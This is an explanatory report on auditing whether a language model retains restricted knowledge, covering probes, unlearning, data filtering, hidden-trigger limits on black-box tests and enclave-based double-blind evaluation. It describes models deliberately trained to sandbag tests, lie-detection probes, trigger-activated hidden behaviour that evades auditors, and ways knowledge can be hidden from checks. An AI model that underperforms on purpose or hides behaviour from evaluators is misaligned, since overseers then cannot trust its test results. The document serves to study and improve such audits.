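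Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 subjects with about five questions each, and tested each probe on subjects it had not seen in training. For six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.58 to 0.68. Wikipedia page views, a simple measure of a subject's fame, had a correlation with actual accuracy of at most 0.32. When the researchers trained a model on paragraphs about one subject, the model's accuracy on that subject rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score rose by 0.18.

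This method would expose little of the manual in the example, because the auditor needs only the names of the equipment, although some of those may be secret too. But the estimate is coarse. A score of 55% for Napoleon does not show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. The scores also tended to be too high for subjects the models knew little about, and the developer claims that the model knows little about the manual.

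In a narrower test, *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) uses a model's activations at the end of a name to predict whether the name belongs to a real entity or an invented one. The signal was strongest just before the middle layer. This measures familiarity, and a model can recognise a pump's name without knowing the pump's operating pressure.

Aijaz and colleagues tested whether a probe could distinguish facts a model knew from facts it got wrong. For each of three models, they sampled eight answers per question and chose 5,000 examples, half of them known facts and half facts the model got wrong all eight times. The probe used the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Its AUC was 0.953 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.923 for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.890 for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The AUC was lower for larger models,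 but three models from two families are too few to predict the result at 70 billion parameters.

The labels in this experiment came from the models' own answers, which limits the experiment's use in an audit. If a model stored a fact but failed to produce it in eight attempts, the probe learned to classify that fact as unknown. Aijaz and colleagues consider such cases rare, because more than 90% of the facts labelled unknown never appeared in any of the eight samples. But eight samples are few. Gekhman and colleagues still found stored answers that the model had not produced after 1,000 samples. A probe trained on these labels could save the auditor from collecting answers, but it might miss knowledge that the answers don't show.

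### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also score well because it has learned the facts itself. Suppose the auditor trains a probe with 8,193 adjustable numbers on the 200 secret questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, for a total of 400 examples. With so many more adjustable numbers than examples, training can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the auditor assigns them at random. A perfect score on those 400 examples would therefore be no evidence that the model knew the manual.

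Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this effect. In a control task, researchers replace the real labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising them. They then calculate

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 92% accuracy on real labels and 88% on random ones has a selectivity of only 4 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used relevant information.

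Random labels are an imperfect baseline. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probing method for identifying parts of speech reached 74% accuracy when each word had a random label, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. The paper questions whether the probe alone explains this success. An activation that identifies a word also helps a probe find the label assigned to that word.

Newer controls test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed this control by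 an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had learned more than position.

An auditor also needs to test the probe on facts that were not in its training data. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on about 2,000 questions that shared no facts with the test questions. Most were questions the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn how activations differ between right and wrong answers when the model knows which is which. For the manual, the auditor should assign each chapter or machine entirely to training or to testing, because two differently worded questions may depend on the same pressure reading.

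A probe may detect that a question is easy without detecting anything particular to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used either a model's own activations or those of other models reading the same question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On full test sets, the other models' activations usually worked about as well. The models agreed on roughly 80% of the factual questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success often predicted another's.

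When Ashuach and colleagues tested only the questions on which two models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. Some of the information about facts was therefore specific to the model, but agreement between the models had hidden this in the full test sets.

Other comparisons also show how much researchers can predict without a model's activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt, a difference within the noise. *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (2025) predicts which facts a model knows without running that model, using separate models that turn text into vectors. The five models that Aijaz and colleagues tested failed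 on largely the same facts. Between 76% and 99% of the facts on one model's list of unknown facts were also unknown to a model from another family.

For the manual, the best comparison would be a model that cannot have seen it, such as one trained before anyone wrote it. If a probe on that model also ranks the true pressures above the false ones, either the questions give away the answers or a competent engineer could work them out without the manual. Only the difference between the two models' results would count as evidence about the developer's weights.

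### Information the model may not use

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it to produce an answer. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run or place into another and let the model continue.

Gottesman and Geva used patching to explain why training a model on one subject made it worse at questions about others while barely changing the probe's scores for those subjects. They selected 85 subjects for which accuracy had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24 on average. For questions about each, they copied the activations for the subject's name from a middle layer into the second-to-last layer, so that the name's representation skipped most of the later layers. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost to its original level. The information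 was still there, but the later layers had been suppressing it.

A developer could cause the same effect, deliberately or by accident, by training a model to stop discussing a subject. Patching might then recover the answers. A successful patch shows that the information can produce a correct answer, which a probe alone does not show, but the model might still not use the information without the patch. A failed patch may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer.

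For patching, the developer has to let the auditor alter activations as well as read them. Patching also makes the model write out the restricted facts, which the auditor wanted to avoid, whereas a probe doesn't require the model to write anything.

### Trading access for data and compute

Developers often resist giving auditors access to activations, so it matters whether more questions or a larger probe could make up for the lack of it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied access, the number of questions and probe size together in three simulated audits. Their probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than the linear probe described above. The lowest level of access covered only the model's output. The next added its output scores, and later levels added its layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

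| Audit | Models | What the probe estimated | Data | Probe size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | Difference in average predictions for two groups | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the developer had reported the response to a different input | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
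| Lie detection | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters | Whether a reply was a lie | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

The small classifiers had five inputs and three hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on artificial data. In the fairness audit, the quantity of interest was the difference between a classifier's average predictions $f(x)$ for groups 0 and 1:

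$$\Delta = \left|\, \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid A = 0] \,\right|$$

More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had about 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the difference depends entirely on outputs, which the auditor can already see.

In the manipulation audit, the simulated developer answered a query with the model's response to a similar input from the opposite class, on which the model was about as confident. A probe that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however much data or compute it had. On average, output scores raised the AUC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the first layer added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input and probably retains details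 that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

The lie-detection audit is closest to the manual example because it used language models of realistic size. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions.

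The layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the probe had an AUC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, the AUC was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

These averages hide differences between models. Moving from the text of the replies alone to full access raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.99 for Mistral and from 0.91 to 0.99 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore set the required access too high or too low for another.

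The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Goyal and colleagues tested three: denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose, choosing a wrong answer under similar pressure, and claiming the opposite of an established self-description. The average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For wrong choices under pressure, the AUC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

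Once the probe had seen about 560 transcripts, more training data usually made this transfer worse. More access also made it worse for some kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which may be absent when a model lies for other reasons. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit, with signals of truthfulness carrying over only between tasks that used similar skills.

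The absolute scores may be higher than a real auditor could expect, because the charts of these trade-offs show the best of 64 runs on the test data, and an auditor would not know in advance which run was best. But better probe designs might achieve more with the same resources. None of the three audits measured whether a model had stored a particular text, so the result that one layer is nearly enough may not hold for the manual.

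### Using a probe on the manual

Because probes transfer poorly, it is hard to choose what to train them on. A probe trained on questions from the restricted manual may learn the manual's contents itself, while one trained on public facts may not work on technical specifications. A reasonable compromise is to train the probe on public manuals for similar equipment, with right and wrong values for each specification, and then test it on other public manuals that the developer confirms were in the model's training data. If the probe fails that test, the auditor has no reason to trust a low score on the restricted manual. The auditor also has to work out how many questions a probe needs before a low score can support a claim that the model doesn't know the material.

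A probe also needs the secret as input. To get an activation for the pump question, the auditor has to enter the question and each candidate answer. A likelihood test on a passage likewise requires the passage itself. If each of the 200 questions has one true answer and four false ones, the developer could read every question in its log of the 1,000 inputs and narrow each answer to five possibilities, even if only one number is released at the end.

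The answer key creates a similar difficulty because the machine needs it to calculate $K$. The auditor could keep the key and calculate $K$ elsewhere, but would then need all 1,000 scores from the developer instead of one result. Sealed hardware could hold the questions, the key and the model together, if it can capture activations inside the enclave.

Entering only equipment names, as in Gottesman and Geva's method, would reduce the exposure. The auditor could hide the real names among invented ones, although the developer could run its own familiarity probe to guess which were real. The auditor could also ask for the raw activations and apply the probe in private. This would keep the probe and answer key secret, but the developer's machine would still process every input, and the released activations could leak information about the model.

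## Can an audit show that a model lacks some knowledge?

If the model in the example gets all 200 questions wrong, the result fits the developer's claim but doesn't prove it. Tests can only put an upper bound on how much of the manual the model might still know. How tight that bound is depends on the number of tests, how the auditor chose them, and how reliably each one would reveal knowledge the model has.

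### What a run of clean tests can show

Suppose a model reveals knowledge of the manual in a share $p$ of relevant situations, and an auditor tests $n$ situations picked independently and at random. Each test finds nothing with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them find nothing is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the auditor runs 1,000 tests, this is $0.9999^{1000} = 0.905$. The auditor would miss the knowledge about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs $(1-p)^n$ to be no more than 0.05, which means

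$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

or about 30,000 tests.

The same equation gives a limit on $p$ after $n$ clean tests. Set $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and take logarithms. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small,

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 200 clean answers, the upper limit on the true rate is 1.5%, because a higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. If the questions cover the manual evenly, the model could still know 9,000 of the manual's 600,000 characters. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 questions, or one for every 20 characters, and the manual probably doesn't contain that many separate facts. Rewording the existing questions wouldn't help much, because 150 versions of the pump question still test only one fact.

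The $3/n$ rule also assumes that a test always reveals knowledge the model has. If a test does so only with probability $s$, the limit becomes $3/(sn)$. After 200 clean answers, the limit is 3% of the manual if $s = 0.5$ and 15% if $s = 0.1$. Gekhman and colleagues found facts that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts even though scores computed from its activations ranked them correctly, so for some facts $s$ is close to zero when the auditor reads only the answers. An auditor could estimate $s$ on public manuals known to be in the training data, but the estimate would be too high if the developer had trained the model to withhold this manual.

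Multiple-choice questions weaken the limit further, because an ignorant model guesses some answers correctly. With one true pressure and four false ones per question, guessing would give about 40 correct answers out of 200. A score of 40 is compatible, at the same 95% level, with a model that knows about 7% of the answers. A model can also beat chance without knowing the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of four options scored 46% on a well-known test of hazardous biology, where random guesses would score 25%.

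### Hidden behaviour that tests rarely trigger

These calculations assume that the tests resemble the conditions in which the model will be used. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) worked out how wrong an auditor can be when the tests don't. The theorems concern a model with an internal switch. Inputs that turn the switch on are rare in tests but common in use, and while it is off the model behaves exactly like a safe one. This can happen unintentionally, as in one of Srivastava's examples, where a self-driving car is tested with little snow and then used in a snowy region.

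Suppose the model recites passages from the manual only when a request contains a certain spare-part code. Each response gets a loss between 0 and 1, which here is 1 if the response reveals the manual and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor wants to estimate the risk, the average loss in real use.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ | Number of test inputs | 1,000 |
| $\varepsilon$ | Share of test inputs that turn the switch on | 1 in 10,000 |
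| $\delta$ | Share of inputs in real use that turn it on | 20% |
| $L$ | Difference in average loss between switch on and switch off | 1 |
| $\alpha_0$ | Chance that a probe correctly passes an input when the switch is off | 0.9 |
| $\alpha_1$ | Chance that the probe correctly flags an input when the switch is on | 0.9 |
| $\gamma$ | Probe quality, $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$ | 0.8 |
| $\varepsilon_R$ | Largest error in the estimated risk that the auditor will accept | 0.05 |
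| $\eta$ | Accepted chance of a larger error | 0.05 |

A passive auditor draws test inputs at random and sees only the outputs. For any method of estimating the risk, the average error on either the safe model or the unsafe one must be at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

which is at least $5\delta L/24$ when $m\varepsilon$ is no more than 1/6. In the example, the first formula gives 0.05 × 0.905 = 0.045. About 90% of the time, none of the 1,000 inputs contains the code, and the two models give identical answers. The auditor then has to report the same risk for both, although the true risk is 0 for one and 0.2 for the other. A report of 0.1 would be wrong by 0.1 either way, so the bound is conservative. With 30,000 tests it drops to 0.0025.

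An adaptive auditor chooses each question in light of earlier answers. To show that this may not help, Srivastava scatters the inputs that turn on the switch at random, so that every new question has the same small chance of being one of them. The worst-case average error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

or at least $7\varepsilon L/32$ when $m\varepsilon$ is no more than 1/8. In the example this is only 0.0000225. The formula contains $\varepsilon$ instead of $\delta$ because inputs scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in tests. The hidden risk itself is then only 1 in 10,000, so the theorem shows that an adaptive auditor can miss a small risk but not that it can miss a large one.

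In Srivastava's framework, a large risk can stay hidden from an adaptive auditor only if someone knows a secret that the auditor lacks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour can evade every efficient inspection of a model's inputs and outputs. The theorem doesn't cover auditors who can read the weights. Srivastava also built the models in these proofs to be as hard to test as possible, and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain hidden switches. For the manual, the cryptographic result matters mainly if the auditor suspects the developer of deliberate deception.

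### Can a look inside avoid the limit?

Srivastava also considers an auditor who can read the switch with a probe. To estimate the risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, except with probability $\eta$, the theorem asks for a sample of inputs from real use and another from the evaluation, each of size

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

With the values in the table, $18/(0.8^2 \times 0.05^2)$ is 11,250 and $\ln 240$ is 5.48, so each sample needs about 61,700 inputs. If the probe's quality were 0.4 instead of 0.8, each would need four times as many.

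The auditor must know $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ in advance. But measuring $\alpha_1$ requires inputs that turn the switch on, and an auditor who has those has already found the hidden behaviour. A value measured on some other behaviour may not carry over. When Goyal and colleagues tried their lie-detection probes on an unfamiliar kind of lie, the probes did no better than guessing on two models. Performance that poor would put $\gamma$ near zero, and no sample would be large enough.

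The requirement for inputs from real use limits the probe's usefulness even more, because an auditor who has those inputs can often test the model without a probe. If 20% of real requests contain the part code, a sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including it at least once. If the auditor can also grade the responses, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result on which Srivastava's proof relies, about 740 real requests are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. A probe is useful mainly when the auditor can run real requests through the model but can't judge the answers.

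The proof also has an error in how it corrects the losses for the probe's mistakes. In the example, even if both samples contain the part code at its true rate of 20%, the estimated risk approaches 0.11 instead of 0.20 as the samples grow. The formula is a reasonable guide to how quickly the work grows as the probe gets worse or the tolerance gets smaller, but an auditor shouldn't quote it as a guarantee.

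### Never learned, removed or not shown

The model may give a wrong pressure for the pump because it never learned the right one, because the developer removed the right one after training, or because the right one is still in the weights but doesn't reach the output. The developer's claim is false only in the last case, but the auditor sees the same wrong answer in all three.

Developers try to remove knowledge by unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model forget chosen material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes true forgetting from weakened internal knowledge and from suppressed behaviour, where the model stops giving the answers but may keep the knowledge. It puts most methods based on gradients, the usual signal for adjusting weights, in this last category, and describes true forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

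Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined removal precisely. Let $\theta$ be the weights before unlearning, $U(\theta)$ the weights afterwards, and $Y$ the correct answer to a question. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the pump's true pressure had been 12 bar instead of 9, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. A model that never learned the pressure satisfies the same condition. For a claim about what the weights contain, complete removal is therefore as good as never having learned.

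Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger replaced it with a test based on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. They trained a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on the rest. The facts were independent, so learning that one event happened in 1948 could not teach the model the date of another. If the model's score on the remaining facts rose, the extra training must have restored access to knowledge that was still in the weights.

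The experiments mainly used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three unlearning methods, with 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. The measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

When unlearning reduced the model's other scores by no more than 5%, every method left nearly all of the "forgotten" knowledge from the model's original training in place, with a recovery rate of at least 88%.

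Because the questions were multiple-choice, a model that knows none of the answers still has a recovery rate above zero. If the original model scores 80% and guessing scores 25%, the guessing model's recovery rate is 31%. Deeb and Roger also taught a model invented birthdays and then made it forget them. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model may have lost most of this recently added knowledge. As a control, they ran the same training on a model that had never been taught the birthdays. It reached at most 31.2%, which confirms that learning some of the birthdays hardly helped with the rest.

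A failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one. To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model with hidden knowledge, and the test raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%. But they expect the test could fail if each fact were hidden in a different part of a model's weights, because uncovering one fact would not help uncover the others.

For the manual, the auditor could train the model on 160 of the secret questions and test it on the remaining 40. If none of those 40 answers showed knowledge of the manual, the auditor could conclude only that the model knows at most about 7.5% of the material. Training makes the test stronger but leaves fewer questions for it, so the statistical bound is looser. The auditor would also have to put all questions about the same machine in the same set, as when training a probe.

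### Later tests of unlearning

More recent work also finds that unlearning often leaves knowledge in place, but the amount detected varies by test. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 public models, each treated with one of eight unlearning methods. All were meant to forget a set of fictitious authors, so the researchers could compare them with a model that had never learned about those authors.

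The test translates a model's intermediate activations into words. It uses questions that point to an author without naming them, and keeps only those for which the model does not give the name. For each one, it checks whether part of the name is among the ten words that the activations most strongly support. If $A$ is the share of questions where this happens, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never learned}}}$$

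A score of 0 matches the model that never learned about the authors, and a score of 1 matches the model before unlearning. The median score was 0.69. The names were more accessible in 85% of the models than in the one that never learned about the authors, and the difference was statistically significant in 73%. Median scores for individual methods ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

Models with higher scores recovered more knowledge under further training, but the scores did not predict which facts would return. An auditor could use such a score to judge a whole model but not to show that the model had forgotten a particular pressure. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower the score, the scores improved, but the models then recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. A developer who knows the test could therefore pass it by hiding the knowledge more effectively, which is another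 reason to keep the auditor's method secret.

The auditor in the example has no copy of the developer's model that is known to lack the manual. A model trained before the manual existed could serve as a rough substitute, but it would differ in many other ways.

Dingeto reached a more favourable conclusion about unlearning using a different method of reading activations. The method gives a model several possible answers and picks the one whose activations look most like those of correct answers to questions the model is known to answer. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. When models were hiding answers they knew, the method picked the right one 85% to 93% of the time in most tests. After unlearning, it did no better than on questions the models had never been able to answer.

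The two results are compatible because Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt can recover it, and accepts that further training might. An activation-based test can also miss knowledge stored in the weights. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, even though cleverly written prompts can still extract the information. But Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that simple linear readings of activations could still recover information about supposedly forgotten data. If an activation-based test finds the knowledge, that is good evidence that it remains, but a test that finds nothing may simply have missed it.

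Some of the knowledge that remains after unlearning can be recovered without special tools. In an experiment from *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers gave an unlearned model the opening words of the answer, up to where an author's name belonged. The model supplied the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard phrasing rather than removing the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that multi-step questions often recovered more than direct ones.

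Both findings suggest easy additions to the 200 questions. The auditor could begin the model's answer with "The operating pressure of this pump is", or ask for the pressure of the pump that supplies a particular cooling circuit without naming the pump. These variants don't test more independent facts, but they can raise $s$, the chance that a test reveals what the model knows.

### Knowledge kept out of the training data

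A developer can also leave the material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for dual-use biology with a keyword list that removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge in their 6.9-billion-parameter models by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

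They also trained models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous biology. The knowledge came back quickly in models where a method called circuit breaking had only suppressed it. It didn't in the filtered models, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover. This test would suit the manual particularly well because none of the secret questions has to be in the training file, and if training on unrelated text makes the model better at them, the training can't have taught it the answers. But an unchanged score wouldn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, since some forms of suppression may survive unrelated training.

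If a model scores higher after training on the missing material itself, the gain can come from that training, so it doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Training on the removed protein families restored the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model. They also estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would cost less than $100.

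These models had to learn the removed material, so their recovery shows that someone with the right data can undo their ignorance with little training. It isn't evidence that they already had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think getting good data may be the greater obstacle, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. A thief with a copy of the manual would already have the data. The auditor's finding therefore applies only to the committed weights, and a short training run could make it out of date.

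Models trained on filtered data also differ in how much they still know. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers removed medical material from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual words and phrases, it did only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, but they still predicted medical text about as well as a very small unfiltered model. A model can therefore score around chance on an exam and still have some knowledge of the subject.

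*DETER* (2026) combines the approaches by suppressing medical knowledge while training a model on filtered data. In models of 113 million parameters, this made the knowledge harder to restore than suppression alone did, and it did less damage to general performance. *DETER* warns that without filtering, a larger model might have enough capacity to both learn the medical material and suppress it. To rule this out for the manual, the auditor would need evidence about the training data as well as tests of the trained model.

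### An auditing game

None of these experiments shows how well auditors do when they don't know in advance which models are hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this through a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability on a test. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to underperform on certain tests and gave some of the five harmless but odd habits that might confuse the auditors. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

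The testers first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. They then had another 80 hours when they could also train the models. They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. To succeed, they had to assign at least 90% to both sandbagging models and no more than 50% to every harmless model.

| Model | What it was doing | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
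|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25%, missed | 96%, caught |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93%, caught | 49%, missed |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92%, false alarm | 92%, false alarm |
| Maple | Harmless | 91%, false alarm | 49%, cleared |
| Yew | Harmless | 95%, false alarm | 95%, false alarm |

Before they could train the models, the testers classified one of the five correctly and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed. With training, they classified two correctly, while coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models at first and two at the end. Their percentages may overstate how sure they were, because the rules rewarded probabilities above 90%. With only five models and one team of testers, the results are also weak evidence of how often other auditors would raise false alarms.

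Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods in total. They tried sandbagging probes, noise injection and sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts for suspicious mistakes | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; often flagged harmless models |
| Changing the prompt to raise scores | Harmless models often improved as much as sandbagging ones |
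| Making the model write the user's side of a conversation | Did not separate the two groups |
| Probes for deception | Raised scores for Cedar on many tests; odd habits caused false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging | About as useful as the deception probes; could not catch Oak |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Best scores rose about 9% on sandbagged tests and 4% on others, too inconsistently to rely on |
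| Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more readable features | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have prevented false alarms |
| Training on one correct example from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbagging models; some harmless models improved too |
| Training on an example from a different test | Worked for Cedar, failed for Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement |

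Training the model on a single correct example from the same test was the most effective method. The testers caught Cedar with it but ran out of time to try it on Oak's sandbagged test, where a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. But it also raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so the testers kept suspecting that harmless model. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An auditor who only wants to know a model's full ability can train it and record the new score, without deciding why the old one was lower.

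The team that built the models was not allowed to train them against probes or other readings of their internals, so a determined developer could make detection harder than it was here. Detection could also be easier in other cases, because these models had learned directly when to underperform, while a model that had to work this out in writing might reveal that it was underperforming. Both sandbagging models started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so they match the developer's model in size but don't show how other families would behave.

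The false alarms may also be less of a problem for the manual than they were in the game. A harmless model can get better at science questions by learning how to approach them from one worked example, but the pressure of one pump doesn't reveal the settings of unrelated machines. If training on one question and answer raised the score on the other 199 well above guessing, hidden knowledge would be a likely explanation. The auditor would still need to run the same training on a model that can't have seen the manual, in case models can learn from the example how to spot the right option.

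*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the contest, notes that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model. The developer in the example would have to grant that permission, and the auditor would have to put at least one secret question and its answer into a training file on the developer's machine.

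## Can a model be tested when both sides keep secrets?

The tests described so far put the developer's weights and the auditor's questions on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can normally read both. *TRUCE* (2024), an early proposal for private benchmarking, describes two ways to keep each side's files secret from the other. A third party that both sides trust could host the model and the test, or an enclave could host them, with each side encrypting its files so that only the enclave could open them. Using an enclave means trusting hardware and software instead of an organisation, so both sides need to know exactly what the hardware and software guarantee.

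### How an enclave works

A company that rents out computers could read its customers' data, or it could run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both. At the factory, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

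To keep data private, the chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the hardware also blocks access by the operating system's kernel and disables the debugging tools that could monitor or alter a running program.

Attestation shows which software the enclave is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs a report listing these hashes. If someone changes a line of code in any layer, that layer's hash no longer matches the expected value. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of keys at start-up and puts the public one in the signed report. The auditor uses this key to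 set up an encrypted connection, so the questions can reach only the enclave the report describes.

The auditor can't learn much from a hash alone, because a program that forwards every question to the developer also has a valid hash. Enclave software therefore needs reproducible builds, which means its makers publish the source code and a build process that always produces an identical file. The auditor can read the source, build the file and compare its hash with the one in the report, or ask someone it trusts to do so. The auditor also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

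Even published software can have weaknesses. If an enclave accepted remote logins, an administrator could wait for the auditor to check the report, then log in and change the program. Enclaves therefore run modified operating systems that don't support a keyboard, screen or remote login, and applications that can send out very little data.

The auditor can't check the lowest layer, the processor's internal code, because Intel and AMD don't publish it. Trask and colleagues reply that the auditor already relies on the processor's maker for the signature. The internal code is also identical for every user of the hardware, so a machine's operator can't install a special version to spy on one auditor.

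Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) describes how recent Nvidia GPUs extend the protected area. The processor encrypts everything it sends to the GPU, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. Data in the GPU's memory stays unencrypted, so calculations run at almost full speed.

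### A double-blind evaluation, step by step

An enclave protects a customer from the owner of the machine, but an audit has two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start with a simpler case, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs the name of the richer person and deletes everything. Both read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and send in their balances.

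This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an audit, the code may be secret too, since the code that runs the model reveals its architecture and the grading code reveals what the auditor is looking for. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party redact parts of its code. They point out that even secret code is made of simple operations from public libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that no single operation reveals anything secret. Software in the enclave checks that the redacted parts use only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Without seeing how the model's layers connect, the auditor can confirm that the hidden code can't pass the auditor's questions to the developer.

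Even if the hidden code passes the check and contains only permitted operations, it could still run a different model from the one the developer sells. The auditor needs other evidence that the two models are the same.

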